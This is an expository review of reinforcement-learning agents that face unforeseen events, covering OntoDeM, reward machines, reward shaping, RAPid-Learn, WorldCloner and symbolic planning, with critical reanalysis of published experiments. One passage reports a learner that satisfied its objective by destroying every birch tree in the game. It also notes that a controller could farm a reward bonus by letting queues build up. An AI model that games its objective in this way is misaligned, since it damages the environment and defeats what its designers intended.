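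Those assumptions can fail even when every stated condition is true. Suppose a power cut shuts down all the servers near a hospital. A distant server could still process the health-care tasks, slowly, but the distance mask gives it zero probability of being chosen. The rule is working as written, since the server is far away. But the rule makes sense only when a nearer server is available, and nobody included that condition. More experience doesn't help, because the agent never tries the distant server and so never learns that it works. An engineer could add an exception for when no nearby server responds, but only after thinking of this possibility.

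Soft guidance still lets the agent try actions that the rules don't suggest. Suppose three of the ten servers are near the hospital, and the rules suggest those three, each with a confidence of 0.8. When the agent explores, it still chooses one of the seven distant servers 37% of the time. If those attempts succeed, it can learn to prefer the distant servers despite the rules.

Favouring the actions that rules suggest speeds up learning in normal cases, but it slows the discovery of exceptions even when the rules are only slightly wrong. In the example with five actions, one of them suggested, each of the other actions has a probability of one in eight instead of one in five. If an exceptional event requires three particular unsuggested actions in a row, random exploration finds that sequence once in 512 attempts with guidance and once in 125 without it.

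Some actions are unacceptable even once. If guidance lowered the probability of conflicting green lights to one in a thousand, a controller that decides every five seconds would still show them about 17 times a day. A strict mask makes sense for such actions, because the harm is severe and it is hard to imagine an event that would require them. The distance rule would be better as advice, because breaking it wastes only a little time and exceptions are easy to imagine.

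Rules for emergencies fit neither pattern well. The ambulance rule should be strong the first time, when the controller has no relevant experience, and open to correction later, for example if switching immediately traps the ambulance behind turning cars. This suggests a weight that starts high in unfamiliar situations and falls as the agent gains experience, the reverse of OntoDeM's $\alpha$. The agent would need to recognise unfamiliar situations, but a loop detector cannot distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles.

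## Changing goals and rewards when something unexpected happens

Masks, overrides and rankings affect which action an agent takes, but the agent is still rewarded for the same things as before the unforeseen event. Suppose a traffic-light controller is rewarded for reducing total waiting time. An ambulance has waited 20 seconds at a red light, while on the other road five cars that have waited 10 seconds each have just got a green. If the controller chooses Keep and the cars leave within five seconds, total waiting time falls from 70 seconds to 25, for a reward of 45. If it chooses Switch and the ambulance leaves, total waiting time rises to 75 seconds, for a reward of −5. More training would make the controller more likely to keep the ambulance waiting. Similarly, a factory scheduler that is rewarded for keeping machines busy gains nothing by interrupting a routine job for an urgent order,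 because the machine is equally busy either way.

Changing the reward does not immediately change the agent's decisions. Suppose a Q-learning controller estimates the return from Keep at 40 and from Switch at 20, and a new goal raises the true return from Switch to 120. With a learning rate of 0.1, trying Switch three times raises its estimate to 30, then 39, then 47. The agent therefore has to choose Switch three times against its estimates before it comes to prefer Switch, and by then the ambulance has probably gone. New rewards mainly help with adaptation, unless the agent can predict the effects of its actions and compare them under the new reward before it acts.

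### Noticing that something has changed

In *Using ontology to guide reinforcement learning agents in unseen situations*, Ghanadbashi and Golpayegani (2022) proposed a method for replacing an agent's goal while it operates. The method later became part of OntoDeM, and Ghanadbashi's thesis describes it in detail. The agent reconsiders its goal when the reward leaves a set range, the state changes by more than a threshold, or something important appears.

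To measure the change in state, the program reduces each state to a single number $V$ and compares it with the number from the step before:

$$D_t = |V_{t-1} - V_t|$$

OntoDeM's concept weights determine importance. The trigger activates if one concept has a high weight or if the total weight is higher than any the agent has encountered under its current goal.

The triggers respond to different events. If an accident blocks 40 cars for one five-second step, total waiting time rises by 200 seconds, and the reward of −200 may well be out of range. One ambulance hardly affects the reward, but its weight can activate the importance trigger. Some events activate none of the three triggers. A queue that grows by one car per step gains 60 cars in five minutes without exceeding a distance threshold of two. If $V$ is the number of waiting cars, a queue of ten can also disappear from one road and form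 on another with no change in $V$. A street parade has no weight unless an engineer has assigned one in advance.

The thesis defines the limits of the reward range as the lowest and highest rewards the agent can receive, and the distance threshold as the largest possible difference between successive states. If these definitions are taken literally, the agent could never cross the limits or the threshold. They make sense only as limits on what is normal, which an engineer has to estimate. If the limits are too narrow, the agent changes its goal every rush hour, and if they are too wide, it ignores accidents. Ghanadbashi names choosing the thresholds as a main difficulty of the method.

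### Choosing a stored goal

After a trigger, the agent first searches a set of stored goals, each linked to an observation by a rule. The reasoner finds the matching rules by forward chaining. If several match, the agent can choose by its preferences and constraints, or by the weights of the concepts in the rules. Suppose one rule links a long queue in the rain to the goal of reducing total waiting time, and another links a long queue containing an ambulance to the goal of reducing the ambulance's waiting time. If it is raining and a long queue contains an ambulance, both rules match, and the agent picks the second because "ambulance" has a higher weight than "rain".

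The stored goals are limited to events that an engineer foresaw, but they can still be very useful. The thesis describes only an update to the reward function, so the agent may have to learn a policy for the new goal during the emergency. An engineer could avoid this delay by training a policy for each stored goal in advance.

### Rewarding a return to the previous state

If no stored goal matches, the agent creates one that rewards similarity to the previous state:

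$$R'_t = \frac{1}{D_t}$$

Domain experts decide how to combine the similarity reward with the ordinary reward. One option is to give similarity precedence until the agent is back in a state it knows. This is reasonable because a policy is most reliable in familiar conditions, but the formula compares the current state with the one a step earlier, not with a familiar one. Soon after an accident, that earlier state is already part of the traffic jam.

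Suppose the number of waiting cars has risen from 7 to 40. The table gives the reward for several outcomes of the next step. The last column uses a corrected formula, in which $D_{ref}$ is the distance from a state saved before the accident.

| Cars waiting after the next step | $D$ | $1/D$ | $1/(1+D_{ref})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (nothing moves) | 0 | undefined | 0.029 |
| 39 | 1 | 1 | 0.030 |
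| 30 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.042 |
| 7 (full recovery) | 33 | 0.03 | 1 |

Under the original formula, full recovery earns the least reward. A frozen jam makes $D$ zero, so the formula divides by zero, and a nearly frozen jam can make the reward arbitrarily large. Saving a reference state makes full recovery earn the most, and adding 1 to the denominator prevents the division by zero. Even then, the reward hardly changes while the jam is large, when the agent most needs guidance. Using $-D_{ref}$ as the reward would increase it by the same amount for every car the agent clears.

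The traffic experiment avoids the problem by using a different quantity. According to the thesis, a rule first infers that a road is congested, and the agent then maximises the position coordinates of the vehicles on that road. This means moving them forward, so stationary traffic earns no reward. The goal is sensible for congestion, but someone chose it with congestion in mind, so the experiment does not test a general response to events without a stored goal. The published rule also infers congestion from a single stationary vehicle, which occurs at almost every red light, whereas the experiment defines congestion as a line of more than ten vehicles.

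A return to the previous state may also be impossible or undesirable. If roadworks close a lane for a month, the controller has to find a good pattern for the remaining lanes. *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* (2024), a later paper from the same research group, acknowledges that the earlier method could create only one kind of new goal, a return to a previous normal state.

### Reward machines

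That paper builds on reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine is a finite-state machine, a set of states and the events that lead from one to another, with a reward function for each transition. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that has to collect both coffee and mail. The machine has four states: nothing collected, only mail, only coffee, and both. If the robot picks up coffee first, the machine moves to "only coffee" and might return a reward of 0, then 1 when the robot picks up the mail.

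Picking up the mail is worth 1 only if the robot already has the coffee, so the reward depends on earlier events. This breaks the Markov assumption unless the agent also knows the machine's state. Q-learning for reward machines therefore keeps separate estimates $Q^u$ for each machine state $u$, and uses every experience to update all of them. The update is the usual one for Q-learning, except that each $Q^u$ moves towards the target

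$$r_u + \gamma \max_{b} Q^{u'}(s',b)$$

where $r_u$ and $u'$ are the reward and the next machine state that would have followed from $u$. When the robot picks up coffee with nothing else in hand, it also learns that the same action would have completed the task if it had already had the mail. Yu and colleagues note that this method is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. A hierarchical variant, which learns a separate policy for each transition, is effective but may settle on a worse overall policy.

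A reward machine makes it easy to change an agent's goal partway through a task, but it can react only to events that someone has given it symbols for. For example, if a robot is fetching coffee and the coffee machine breaks, but the reward machine has no symbol for this, the robot stays in the same stage of the task and keeps seeking coffee.

### Drawing events and rewards from an ontology

An ontology might supply the missing symbols and rewards. In 2023, *Ontology-based Adaptive Reward Functions* presented a way to create reward functions from a domain ontology, and *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* extended it to reward machines. The ontology labels each property as positive, negative or neutral. In a factory, a machine's working time is positive, an order's waiting time is negative and an order's size is neutral. The agent obtains candidate rewards by maximising the positive properties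 of what it observes and minimising the negative ones. It then discards any reward that its current action cannot affect. For instance, when the agent is choosing a machine, it discards a reward based on how many machines a group contains, because the choice does not change that number.

To detect events, the agent lists the classes and properties that apply to its current observation. When it chooses an order, the list includes due date, waiting time and priority. When it then chooses a work area, the list includes distance, number of machines and failure rate. Because the list is new, the agent treats it as an event and adds a transition to its reward machine.

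In the factory experiment, the reward machine has six states, which correspond to the six decisions the scheduler makes for every order, so the "new" events are steps of a fixed routine. The paper's own example of an unforeseen event, an urgent order with a tight deadline, would not produce a new symbol because it has the same properties as any other order and differs only in the value of its due date.

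The labels also fix the agent's aims in advance. Long working hours for machines are normally good for output, but during a power shortage idle machines may be preferable. Unless someone changes the label, the agent will keep maximising working time. *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* leaves such changes of context, and the effect of wrong labels, for future work.

A label can also be ambiguous. The paper's ontology labels due dates as positive, so the agent should maximise them. This could mean choosing the order with the latest deadline, but the agent is meant to process urgent orders first, leaving orders with later deadlines in the queue. The label does not specify whether the reward applies to the chosen order or to those left behind, so a programmer has to know this.

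### A larger simulated factory

The experiment, which also appears in the thesis, uses 16 machines. A scheduler has to choose an order and, for that order, a work area, a group of machines, a machine, a place in that machine's queue and a sink (where finished orders go). Either three or six orders arrive per step, and either 5% or 25% of them have a short deadline. Each of the four combinations had ten runs.

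The baseline uses TRPO, the algorithm from the earlier factory experiment, only to choose machines. It always takes the newest order first, processes each machine's queue in order of arrival and makes the other choices at random. The new method uses TRPO for three of the six decisions. It chooses orders by due date, machines by working time and, at four of the 16 machines, the next order in the queue by waiting time. In a second version, three learners focused on due date, waiting time and priority vote on which order to choose. The table gives the average change relative to the baseline.

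| Measure | One learner chooses orders | Three learners vote |
|---|---|---|
| Machine utilisation | +11% | +16% |
| Orders processed | +12% | +17% |
| Average waiting time | −9% | −1% |
| Orders that missed their deadline | −54% | −32% |

With one learner, all the gains were statistically significant. With three learners voting, the factory processed more orders but lost most of the improvement in waiting time and much of the reduction in missed deadlines. Their effect on waiting time was significant in only one of the four scenarios, and their effect on missed deadlines in two. When many orders arrived and a quarter had short deadlines, one learner reduced missed deadlines by 32%, while three reduced them by only 4%.

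The paper attributes the weaker result to conflicting objectives, which a simple vote handles poorly. Suppose order A has the shortest deadline, order B has waited longest and order C has the highest priority. Each gets one vote, which leaves a tie. Order D, which comes second on all three criteria, gets no votes even though it may be the best compromise.

The gains in meeting deadlines are hard to interpret because the baseline takes the newest order first, which leaves old orders at the back of the queue, where they are likely to miss their deadlines. A one-line rule to take the order with the earliest deadline might have achieved much of the improvement without an ontology or a learner. The method also depended on people to select the rewards. The ontology produced 30 candidates for the six decisions, and the experimenters used three of them in one version and five in the other. Running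 the same learners with the same rewards written by hand would have tested whether the ontology helped performance at all or only saved some design work.

### Adding a bonus to the reward

OntoDeM can also keep the original reward and add a bonus, $r' = r + e$. The bonus is an efficiency rate that compares what an action changes with what the agent observed beforehand:

$$e = \frac{\sum_u iw(c_u)\,y_u}{\sum_u iw(c_u)\,x_u}$$

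Here $x_u$ are the observed quantities, $y_u$ the changes and $iw(c_u)$ the concept weights. In the example of the ambulance and the five cars, suppose the ambulance has a weight of 1 and each car 0.2. The weighted waiting time at the start is $1 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 50 = 30$. Switch removes the ambulance's 20, so its bonus is 20/30 = 0.67. Keep removes the cars' weighted 10, so its bonus is 10/30 = 0.33. Both bonuses ignore the waiting time that each action adds on the other road.

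The bonus favours the ambulance, but the ordinary reward is 45 for Keep and −5 for Switch, so Keep still scores higher with the bonus added, at 45.33 to −4.33. The bonus could matter only if the program rescaled one of the terms, which the published formula does not do. Applying the weights directly to waiting time would work better. Keep would then reduce the weighted total from 30 to 25 and Switch would reduce it to 15, so Switch would earn more.

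Dividing by the observed quantity can also raise a bonus when data are missing. If the controller loses the cars' waiting times, the bonus for Switch rises from 0.67 to 1, although nothing at the junction has changed.

The thesis describes the bonus as a form of reward shaping, which means adding rewards that give an agent more frequent feedback. Some forms of shaping change the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this by assigning each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adding only the discounted change in potential:

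$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof is short. When the agent adds up its discounted rewards, the potential it gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving it. In a task that continues indefinitely with bounded potentials, only the first term remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[R_t + F(s_t,s_{t+1})] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For example, let the potential be minus the number of waiting cars. If we ignore discounting, releasing ten cars adds 10 to the reward and letting ten more gather subtracts 10, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. OntoDeM's efficiency bonus isn't guaranteed to preserve the ranking. If it counts only reductions, a controller can collect it repeatedly by letting queues build up and then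 releasing them. Ghanadbashi recognises the general risk that an augmented reward will distort what the agent learns.

However, potential-based shaping cannot solve the ambulance problem, because it preserves the optimal policy. If the best policy under the original reward treats ambulances as cars, so does the best policy after shaping. Shaping is useful when the goal is right but the agent learns to achieve it too slowly. When an event makes the goal itself wrong, the designer has to change the reward in a way that changes the optimal policy.

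### Special vehicles in a traffic grid

Ghanadbashi tested the bonus and the generated goal in a simulated grid of 16 junctions. The unforeseen events were the arrival of ambulances, fuel trucks and trailers, and congestion at half of the junctions. Three or five of these special vehicles appeared every two minutes, on parallel roads, on crossing roads or at random. In two further scenarios, the waiting times of half of all vehicles were missing or inaccurate, and OntoDeM also used its rules for inferring or sampling observations.

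The three baselines were Q-learning, DQN and SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action it actually takes next. Each scenario had ten runs. The table shows the reduction in average waiting time for the three kinds of special vehicle together, relative to the same algorithm without OntoDeM.

| Where special vehicles appeared | Number per two minutes | Q-learning | SARSA | DQN |
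|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads | 3 | 12% | 95% | 98% |
| Parallel roads | 5 | 46% | 85% | 91% |
| Crossing roads | 3 | 6% | 69% | 59% |
| Crossing roads | 5 | 35% | 60% | 26% |
| Random roads | 3 | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Random roads | 5 | 30% | 71% | 75% |
| Random roads, missing data | 5 | 32% | 97% | 55% |
| Random roads, inaccurate data | 5 | 32% | 92% | 69% |

The average reductions are large, but the results for individual vehicle types vary widely. In five of the 72 combinations of vehicle type, scenario and algorithm, special vehicles waited longer with OntoDeM. Trailers on random roads waited 82% longer with Q-learning at the higher frequency. The other four cases occurred on crossing roads, where helping one special vehicle can delay another. The largest increase among these was 37%, for ambulances with DQN, even though ambulances had the highest priority.

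The thesis gives p-values only for the two scenarios with missing or inaccurate data. Of the eight comparisons with DQN, in principle the strongest baseline, only the reduction in waiting time for ambulances with inaccurate data was significant (p = 0.011). With missing data, ambulances waited 64% less on average, but the p-value was 0.21. Four of the eight comparisons with Q-learning were significant, as were seven of the eight with SARSA. The small number of special vehicles may explain much of the variation. Five every two minutes amount to about 40 in a simulation of 1,000 seconds, so a few that get stuck can change the average for their type considerably.

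Ordinary vehicles also waited much less with OntoDeM in the same two scenarios. Their waiting times fell by 42%, 91% and 51% for Q-learning, SARSA and DQN with missing data, and by 39%, 86% and 71% with inaccurate data. Giving priority to special vehicles cannot explain this. One possibility is that the baselines had learned very little. Learning began 300 seconds into each simulation and a decision was allowed every five seconds, which leaves 140 decisions per junction. Unless a run repeated the simulation many times, that is very little experience for a DQN. With complete data, ordinary vehicles did about as well with OntoDeM as without it, so priority for special vehicles is a better explanation of their gains in that scenario.

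Even then, the effect of the reward bonus is unclear. The rule for ambulances also specifies Switch as the next action, so much of the gain may come from the rule rather than the bonus.

Only the congestion scenario tests a generated goal. Ghanadbashi reports that OntoDeM did better than all three baselines there, but by less than in the more complex scenarios with special vehicles. This result modestly supports a goal of moving traffic forward, but not the specific formula $1/D$.

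### A simulated district of Dublin

The Dublin simulation is more realistic but does not test changes of goal or reward. Here OntoDeM used only its methods for improving observations and choosing actions, and the baseline was DQN. The simulation covered about one square kilometre of the city centre, with 29 sets of traffic lights and nearly 1,500 vehicles, starting at 7:30 a.m. The table gives the full results that earlier sections drew on.

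| Scenario | Waiting time, DQN (s) | Waiting time, OntoDeM (s) | Change in waiting time | Change in travel time | Extra trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of waiting times missing | 135 | 117 | −13% | −5% | 29 |
| Half of waiting times inaccurate | 131 | 112 | −14% | −4% | 23 |
| Special vehicles | 130 | 118 | −9% | −4% | 25 |
| Road closures | 141 | 123 | −13% | −5% | 28 |

These gains are smaller than those in the grid but more consistent. Travel time fell by fewer seconds than waiting time. With missing data, for example, vehicles waited 18 seconds less but arrived only 12 seconds sooner, so they spent about six seconds longer in motion. Vehicles may therefore have driven slowly for some of the time they would otherwise have stood still, although the difference could also arise if the extra trips completed were longer.

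The reported p-values are all below 0.001, but they may overstate the certainty. The statistical test assumes that the training runs behind the averages were independent, which they were not if they were successive episodes of one learning process.

### Whether the baselines had the same task

When no data were missing, the agents in the grid may have had much the same observations, since the controller's state includes vehicle type, but their objectives differed. OntoDeM's rules named ambulances, gave them the highest weight and required a switch. A baseline that made an ambulance wait so that five cars could pass was acting in line with its reward.

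The grid results therefore mainly show that a controller instructed to favour certain vehicles usually does so, not that an ontology is the best way to give those instructions. A DQN whose reward counts an ambulance's waiting time ten times would have the same priority without an ontology, though its training would have to include ambulances for it to learn from that reward. A fixed rule that switches the lights for any ambulance would need no training. If OntoDeM also outperformed these two controllers, the instruction to favour ambulances could not fully explain its advantage.

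## Planning with symbolic models and learning what they lack

An agent with a new goal needs a different sequence of actions if the usual way of reaching that goal has stopped working. Trial and error is slow to find long sequences. A program can work out the sequence before the agent moves by using a symbolic action model, which describes what each action requires and what it changes.

### An action model for a crafting task

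Most planning programs read such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL file lists types of object, much like an ontology's class hierarchy, and the facts that can hold of them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which should hold after it. RAPid-Learn, the agent of Goel and colleagues that starts learning when an action does not have its expected effects, uses PDDL for a task modelled on the video game Minecraft. On a 12-by-12 grid, it has to make a pogo stick from wood and rubber. One of its actions, slightly shortened, is:

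```
(:action break
  :precondition (facing tree_log)
  :effect (and (facing air)
               (increase (inventory tree_log) 1)
               (decrease (world tree_log) 1)))
```

The others follow the same pattern:

| Action | Requires | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Craft planks | 1 log | 4 planks |
| Craft sticks | 2 planks | 4 sticks |
| Craft tree tap | 5 planks, 1 stick, facing the crafting table | 1 tree tap |
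| Extract rubber | Holding the tree tap, facing a tree | 1 rubber |
| Craft pogo stick | 2 planks, 4 sticks, 1 rubber, facing the crafting table | 1 pogo stick |

(The published file asks for only four planks before making the tap but then subtracts five, presumably a slip.)

The pogo stick and the tap together need five sticks, which take two batches and use four planks. The tap needs five more planks and the pogo stick two, for a total of 11, so the agent has to break three trees. A planner works this out by chaining actions so that the effects of one satisfy the preconditions of the next. RAPid-Learn uses Metric-FF, which searches forward from the current state, guided by an estimate of how many actions remain.

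The planner always succeeded in the unchanged game, and if someone rearranges the trees, it makes a new plan. It needed no training because people had already written down the recipes. Two purely learned agents needed 247,000 and 1.48 million training steps to reach 95% success, even with extra rewards for intermediate products.

### A failed action as evidence of change

The effects in the model also serve as predictions. After `break`, the agent should have one more log. If it doesn't, something in the model is wrong, and the failed prediction identifies which action to check.

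A policy does not predict the effects of actions. If trees stop yielding logs, an agent with a fixed policy may keep hitting the same tree. An agent that is still learning will eventually find that its value estimates are too high, but bad luck also causes such errors, and the errors do not show which effect failed. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, the error may also appear many steps after its cause.

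The test is only as reliable as the agent's observations and its list of effects. If a sensor misses the new log, the agent infers a change that never happened. On the icy morning at the traffic junction, the agent would notice nothing unless the listed effects of Switch included a shorter queue after, say, 30 seconds.

### Learning only the missing step

Suppose trees now break only if the agent is holding an axe, which lies somewhere on the grid. The RAPid-Learn agent plans as before, walks to a tree, tries to break it and gets no log. If it has no stored remedy for this failure, it sets up a small reinforcement-learning problem around the failed action.

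The agent earns 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the plan can resume. Such a state must include the effects of the failed action (here, a log in the inventory) or of a later action that builds on it, and the planner must be able to find a plan from there to the pogo stick. If the effects hold but no such plan exists, for instance because the agent has turned too much wood into sticks, the agent loses 350 points and the attempt ends. It loses one point for every other step. Each attempt lasts at most 300 steps and begins with the agent following the old plan up to the point of failure. Training normally stops once the agent succeeds in at least 96 of its last 100 attempts.

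Rewarding the agent for making a later action possible helps when the old effect can no longer be achieved. In one test, trees no longer yield logs, but a new action scrapes four planks directly from a tree. An agent rewarded only for logs would never succeed, but a RAPid-Learn agent can earn its reward for the planks and resume the plan one stage later.

The agent stores the learned policy as a substitute for the failed action and runs it whenever that action fails again. The planning model does not change. It still represents trees as breakable with bare hands, so the planner cannot arrange to fetch the axe on the way. Goel and colleagues leave converting the learned policy into a proper symbolic action to future work.

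### Using symbols to narrow the search

RAPid-Learn assumes that whatever is new in the world probably caused the failure. In up to 30% of attempts, the agent first follows a plan to a randomly chosen new object, such as an axe, and starts exploring there. While exploring, it also favours new actions and the action that failed.

One version of this guidance halves the probability of each action that isn't favoured and gives the freed probability to the favoured ones. For example, a combined probability of 0.2 for the favoured actions rises to 0.6. Another version adds a bonus of $c\sqrt{\ln t / N}$ to favoured actions and subtracts it from the others, where $t$ is the current step and $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action. With the published value of $c = 0.0005$, the bonus for an action already tried is at most about 0.0012 in an attempt of 300 steps, which is rarely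 enough to change a decision.

The agent also receives a lot of help in recognising what is new. The environment supplies the names of new objects and actions, and the planner can carry out "approach axe" as a single action. Without these approach actions, unguided exploration failed to solve one of the harder tests. An agent with only a camera would first have to notice the axe and classify it as a separate object.

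### Recovery times

The tests introduced five changes. In the first, only a new kind of tree gives rubber, and the agent has to place the tap in front of it. The second combines two easy problems. The agent must hold an axe, which it already carries, to break trees, and it must spray a burning crafting table with water from its inventory. In the third and fourth, the agent first has to find the axe or the water. The fifth is the change from logs to scraped planks.

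The comparison agents started from networks trained on the original task and continued training in the changed world. Actor-critic transfer reused the policy and the value estimates, while policy reuse kept only the policy. The table gives the average number of steps to adapt, with the success rate after adaptation in brackets.

| Change | RAPid-Learn, bonus | RAPid-Learn, halving | RAPid-Learn, unguided | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
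|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rubber tree | 28,500 (95%) | 32,800 (93%) | 37,300 (91%) | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Axe and fire, easy | 4,020 (97%) | 4,560 (97%) | 6,930 (98%) | 176,000 (93%) | 808,000 (92%) |
| Axe, hard | 2,350 (95%) | 1,300 (85%) | 1,490 (84%) | 98,000 (90%) | 557,000 (92%) |
| Fire, hard | 8,610 (98%) | 4,400 (99%) | 5,120 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) | 790,000 (94%) |
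| Scraped planks | 6,820 (86%) | 2,010 (87%) | 1,720 (96%) | 68,600 (93%) | 193,000 (94%) |

Where both converged, the best version of RAPid-Learn adapted about 40 times faster than actor-critic transfer. Most of this advantage comes from RAPid-Learn having to learn only one missing step and leaving the rest to the planner, whereas the other agents had to fit the change into a single policy for the whole task. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full task description heavily favours their agent, so they gave the others extra rewards in the original training.

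The benefit of guided exploration is much less certain. With the new rubber tree, the bonus saved nearly 9,000 steps on average, but the standard deviation was over 20,000. With scraped planks, unguided exploration was faster and more reliable. One possible reason is that the guidance favours the failed action, and in this test breaking a tree never works again.

These results show adaptation rather than generalisation. At a junction with a decision every five seconds, the fastest recovery in the table would take almost two hours, and recovery from the new rubber tree would take about 40 hours. Such delays might be acceptable for month-long roadworks but not for an ambulance.

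### Trying cheaper repairs first

An agent can recover from many failures without reinforcement learning. If other materials in the game require a tool, it could guess that trees now require one too. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues describe a larger system that tries such guesses first and uses RAPid-Learn as a last resort.

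When an action has only some of its expected effects, the agent corrects the action's description and plans again. When the action has none of them, the agent looks for a plan without it, or repeats it in case the failure was bad luck. It then tries adding preconditions, such as holding a tool. It also tries other actions on the same object, and actions on other objects of the same type, which it finds through a type hierarchy. If breaking a birch fails, for example, it may try an oak. The learner starts only if all of these strategies fail. The learned policy becomes a new action in the model, with preconditions taken from the state where the failure occurred and effects taken from the failed action, so the planner can use it from the start next time.

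The developers tested the learner on four changes they had designed to defeat the symbolic strategies. The agent reached its goal in at most 5% of episodes without the learner and in 10% to 59% with it. A separate team then ran a broader test with 288 changes, 72 of which it had hidden from the developers. The learner raised the success rate only from 64.4% to 66.6%, and since each version of the agent was tested once, that difference could be due to chance. Success also depended heavily on the type of change. Without the learner, the agent reached its goal in 83% of episodes with new objects but in only 41% with changes to the whole environment, such as wind that moves the agent, and adding the learner improved neither rate.

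One of the changes shows how a type hierarchy can mislead a planner. The testers added birches that give no rubber. Because a birch is a tree, the planner treated it as a valid place for a tap and sometimes sent the agent there. The obvious repair was to use an oak, but the program could not find it because, to limit the search, it varied only actions that involve a single object, and this one involved both a tap and a tree. The agent without the learner gave up, while the learner broke every birch on the map so that the planner had only oaks to choose from. This met the stated aim of reaching a state from which a plan works, though it would be a terrible repair in a real forest.

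Adding components did not always help either. One module monitored other characters in the game and flagged unusual behaviour. With both this module and the learner, the success rate fell to 61.9%, the lowest of the four versions. Goel and colleagues suspect that the learner's experiments changed how other characters behaved, and that the module then flagged these changes as further novelties to investigate.

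### Choosing what to learn

An agent that is stuck also needs a sensible target for its learning, and general knowledge about the world may help it find one. In *KB4RL*, Joualy, Demeester and Tsiogkas describe a design in which a robot gets its states and actions from a knowledge base of RDF triples. The entry for "pick up" lists three requirements for the task, which are something to pick up with, an object and a location. The entry for a forklift links the first requirement to its forks, and the entry for a robot arm links it to its gripper. A query then returns the state variables and actions that the robot needs to train a first policy.

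If the robot cannot reach its goal from some states, it compares each of them with the states in which it succeeds and counts the variables that differ (the Hamming distance). For example, a forklift may have to lift a pallet when rigid boxes block the holes on both sides. Two successful states differ from this one in a single variable: in one the holes are free, and in the other the obstacle is soft enough for the forks to push through. A rigid box cannot become soft, so the robot discards the second. It sets "holes free" as the target, learns to remove the box, and can then use its first policy to lift the pallet. In a last round of training, it learns when to use the new action. It may then move a box even when the other side is free, if that is quicker.

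The design needs a reliable way to check which changes are physically possible, and variables that capture the relevant difference. Joualy and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often the nearest successful state is a good target.

Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Fixing symbolic plans with reinforcement learning in object-based action spaces*, also let the agent learn what must happen to objects before it considers how a robot will do it. Their simulation contains a cabinet and a block but no robot. The agent moves the objects directly and learns that the drawer has to open before the block can come out. A separate program then translates these movements into skills that a robot already has. The same solution worked on two robots, a fixed arm and a mobile one, but the paper reports no success rates or training times. The method also requires a simulation that behaves like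 the changed world, and someone may have to build it after the unforeseen event has happened.

### Rules that the agent learns and revises

All these agents begin with a model that people wrote. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents WorldCloner, an agent that learns its own model from what happens in a grid world. The model is a set of rules, each consisting of a range of states, an action and an effect.

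Suppose an agent finds that "forward" moves it one cell at column 2 and later at column 6. It extends the rule to columns 2 to 6, even though it has never tried the action in columns 3 to 5. If it then walks into a wall at column 4, it splits the range into columns 2–3 and 5–6 and adds a rule that "forward" has no effect at column 4. In an empty grid, the rules predicted the next state almost perfectly after about 2,000 steps.

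After training, WorldCloner stops learning and uses its rules to detect changes. It declares a novelty when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when its predictions repeatedly fail in the same state. From then on, a single surprising transition can revise a rule, while a neural world model might need many examples to change its predictions as much.

A neural policy still chooses the actions. It trains on a mixture of 60% real experience and 40% imagined experience that the rules generate. For example, a door that used to open with a yellow key may now open only with a blue one. After the rule for the yellow key fails, the agent can imagine arriving at the door with that key many times, and the policy learns that the key no longer works. But the rules contain nothing about the blue key until the agent has tried it in the real world.

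Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO alone, the algorithm that trains WorldCloner's policy, and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural model of the world and trains its policy only on imagined experience. The table shows the number of real steps each needed to recover, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
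| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |

WorldCloner needed roughly half as many steps as PPO. DreamerV2 was faster than WorldCloner with the new key, but made hundreds of times as many policy updates. There were only three runs, and they varied a lot, so small differences are weak evidence.

The claimed fast, "single-shot" adaptation applies only to the rules, which can change after one transition. The agent's behaviour took up to a million steps to adapt, because the rules influence it only through further training. A planner that used the revised rules could abandon the yellow key immediately. RAPid-Learn's recovery times are far shorter, but it had a different task and a hand-written model, so the results do not show which learning method is better.

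### Planning models from a few demonstrations

People can also supply a planning model by labelling demonstrations instead of writing the model themselves. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a robot learns by imitation, from demonstrations rather than rewards. Each demonstration shows one short skill, such as moving a cube, with an image from before and another from after. A person names the skill and indicates which images show the same situation. The result is a graph of situations and the skills that connect them.

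An answer set program, the kind of logic program that EXPLORER uses, then searches for the simplest set of facts and actions that would produce this graph. For the Towers of Hanoi, it finds a single action equivalent to the puzzle's rule that a piece can move if nothing lies on it or on its destination, and the destination is larger. The program gives the facts arbitrary names such as `p1`, which a person can later interpret as "on" or "clear". The model also shows which objects each skill involves, so the neural controller for that skill receives only their positions relative to the gripper and has less to learn.

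In simulated tests with robot arms, Lorang and colleagues' agent learned to stack nearly perfectly from five demonstrations. On the Towers of Hanoi, neural agents without a symbolic model failed completely, even with 500 demonstrations of the full task. Lorang and colleagues also tested their agent on larger puzzles without further training, from four cubes on three pegs up to seven cubes on five. The original puzzle of three cubes and three pegs has $3^3 = 27$ legal positions and the largest has $5^7 = 78{,}125$, but the same learned rule covers both. The agent's failures came from imprecise movements, not wrong plans, and a few extra demonstrations of the difficult movements helped more than starting again with 30 demonstrations.

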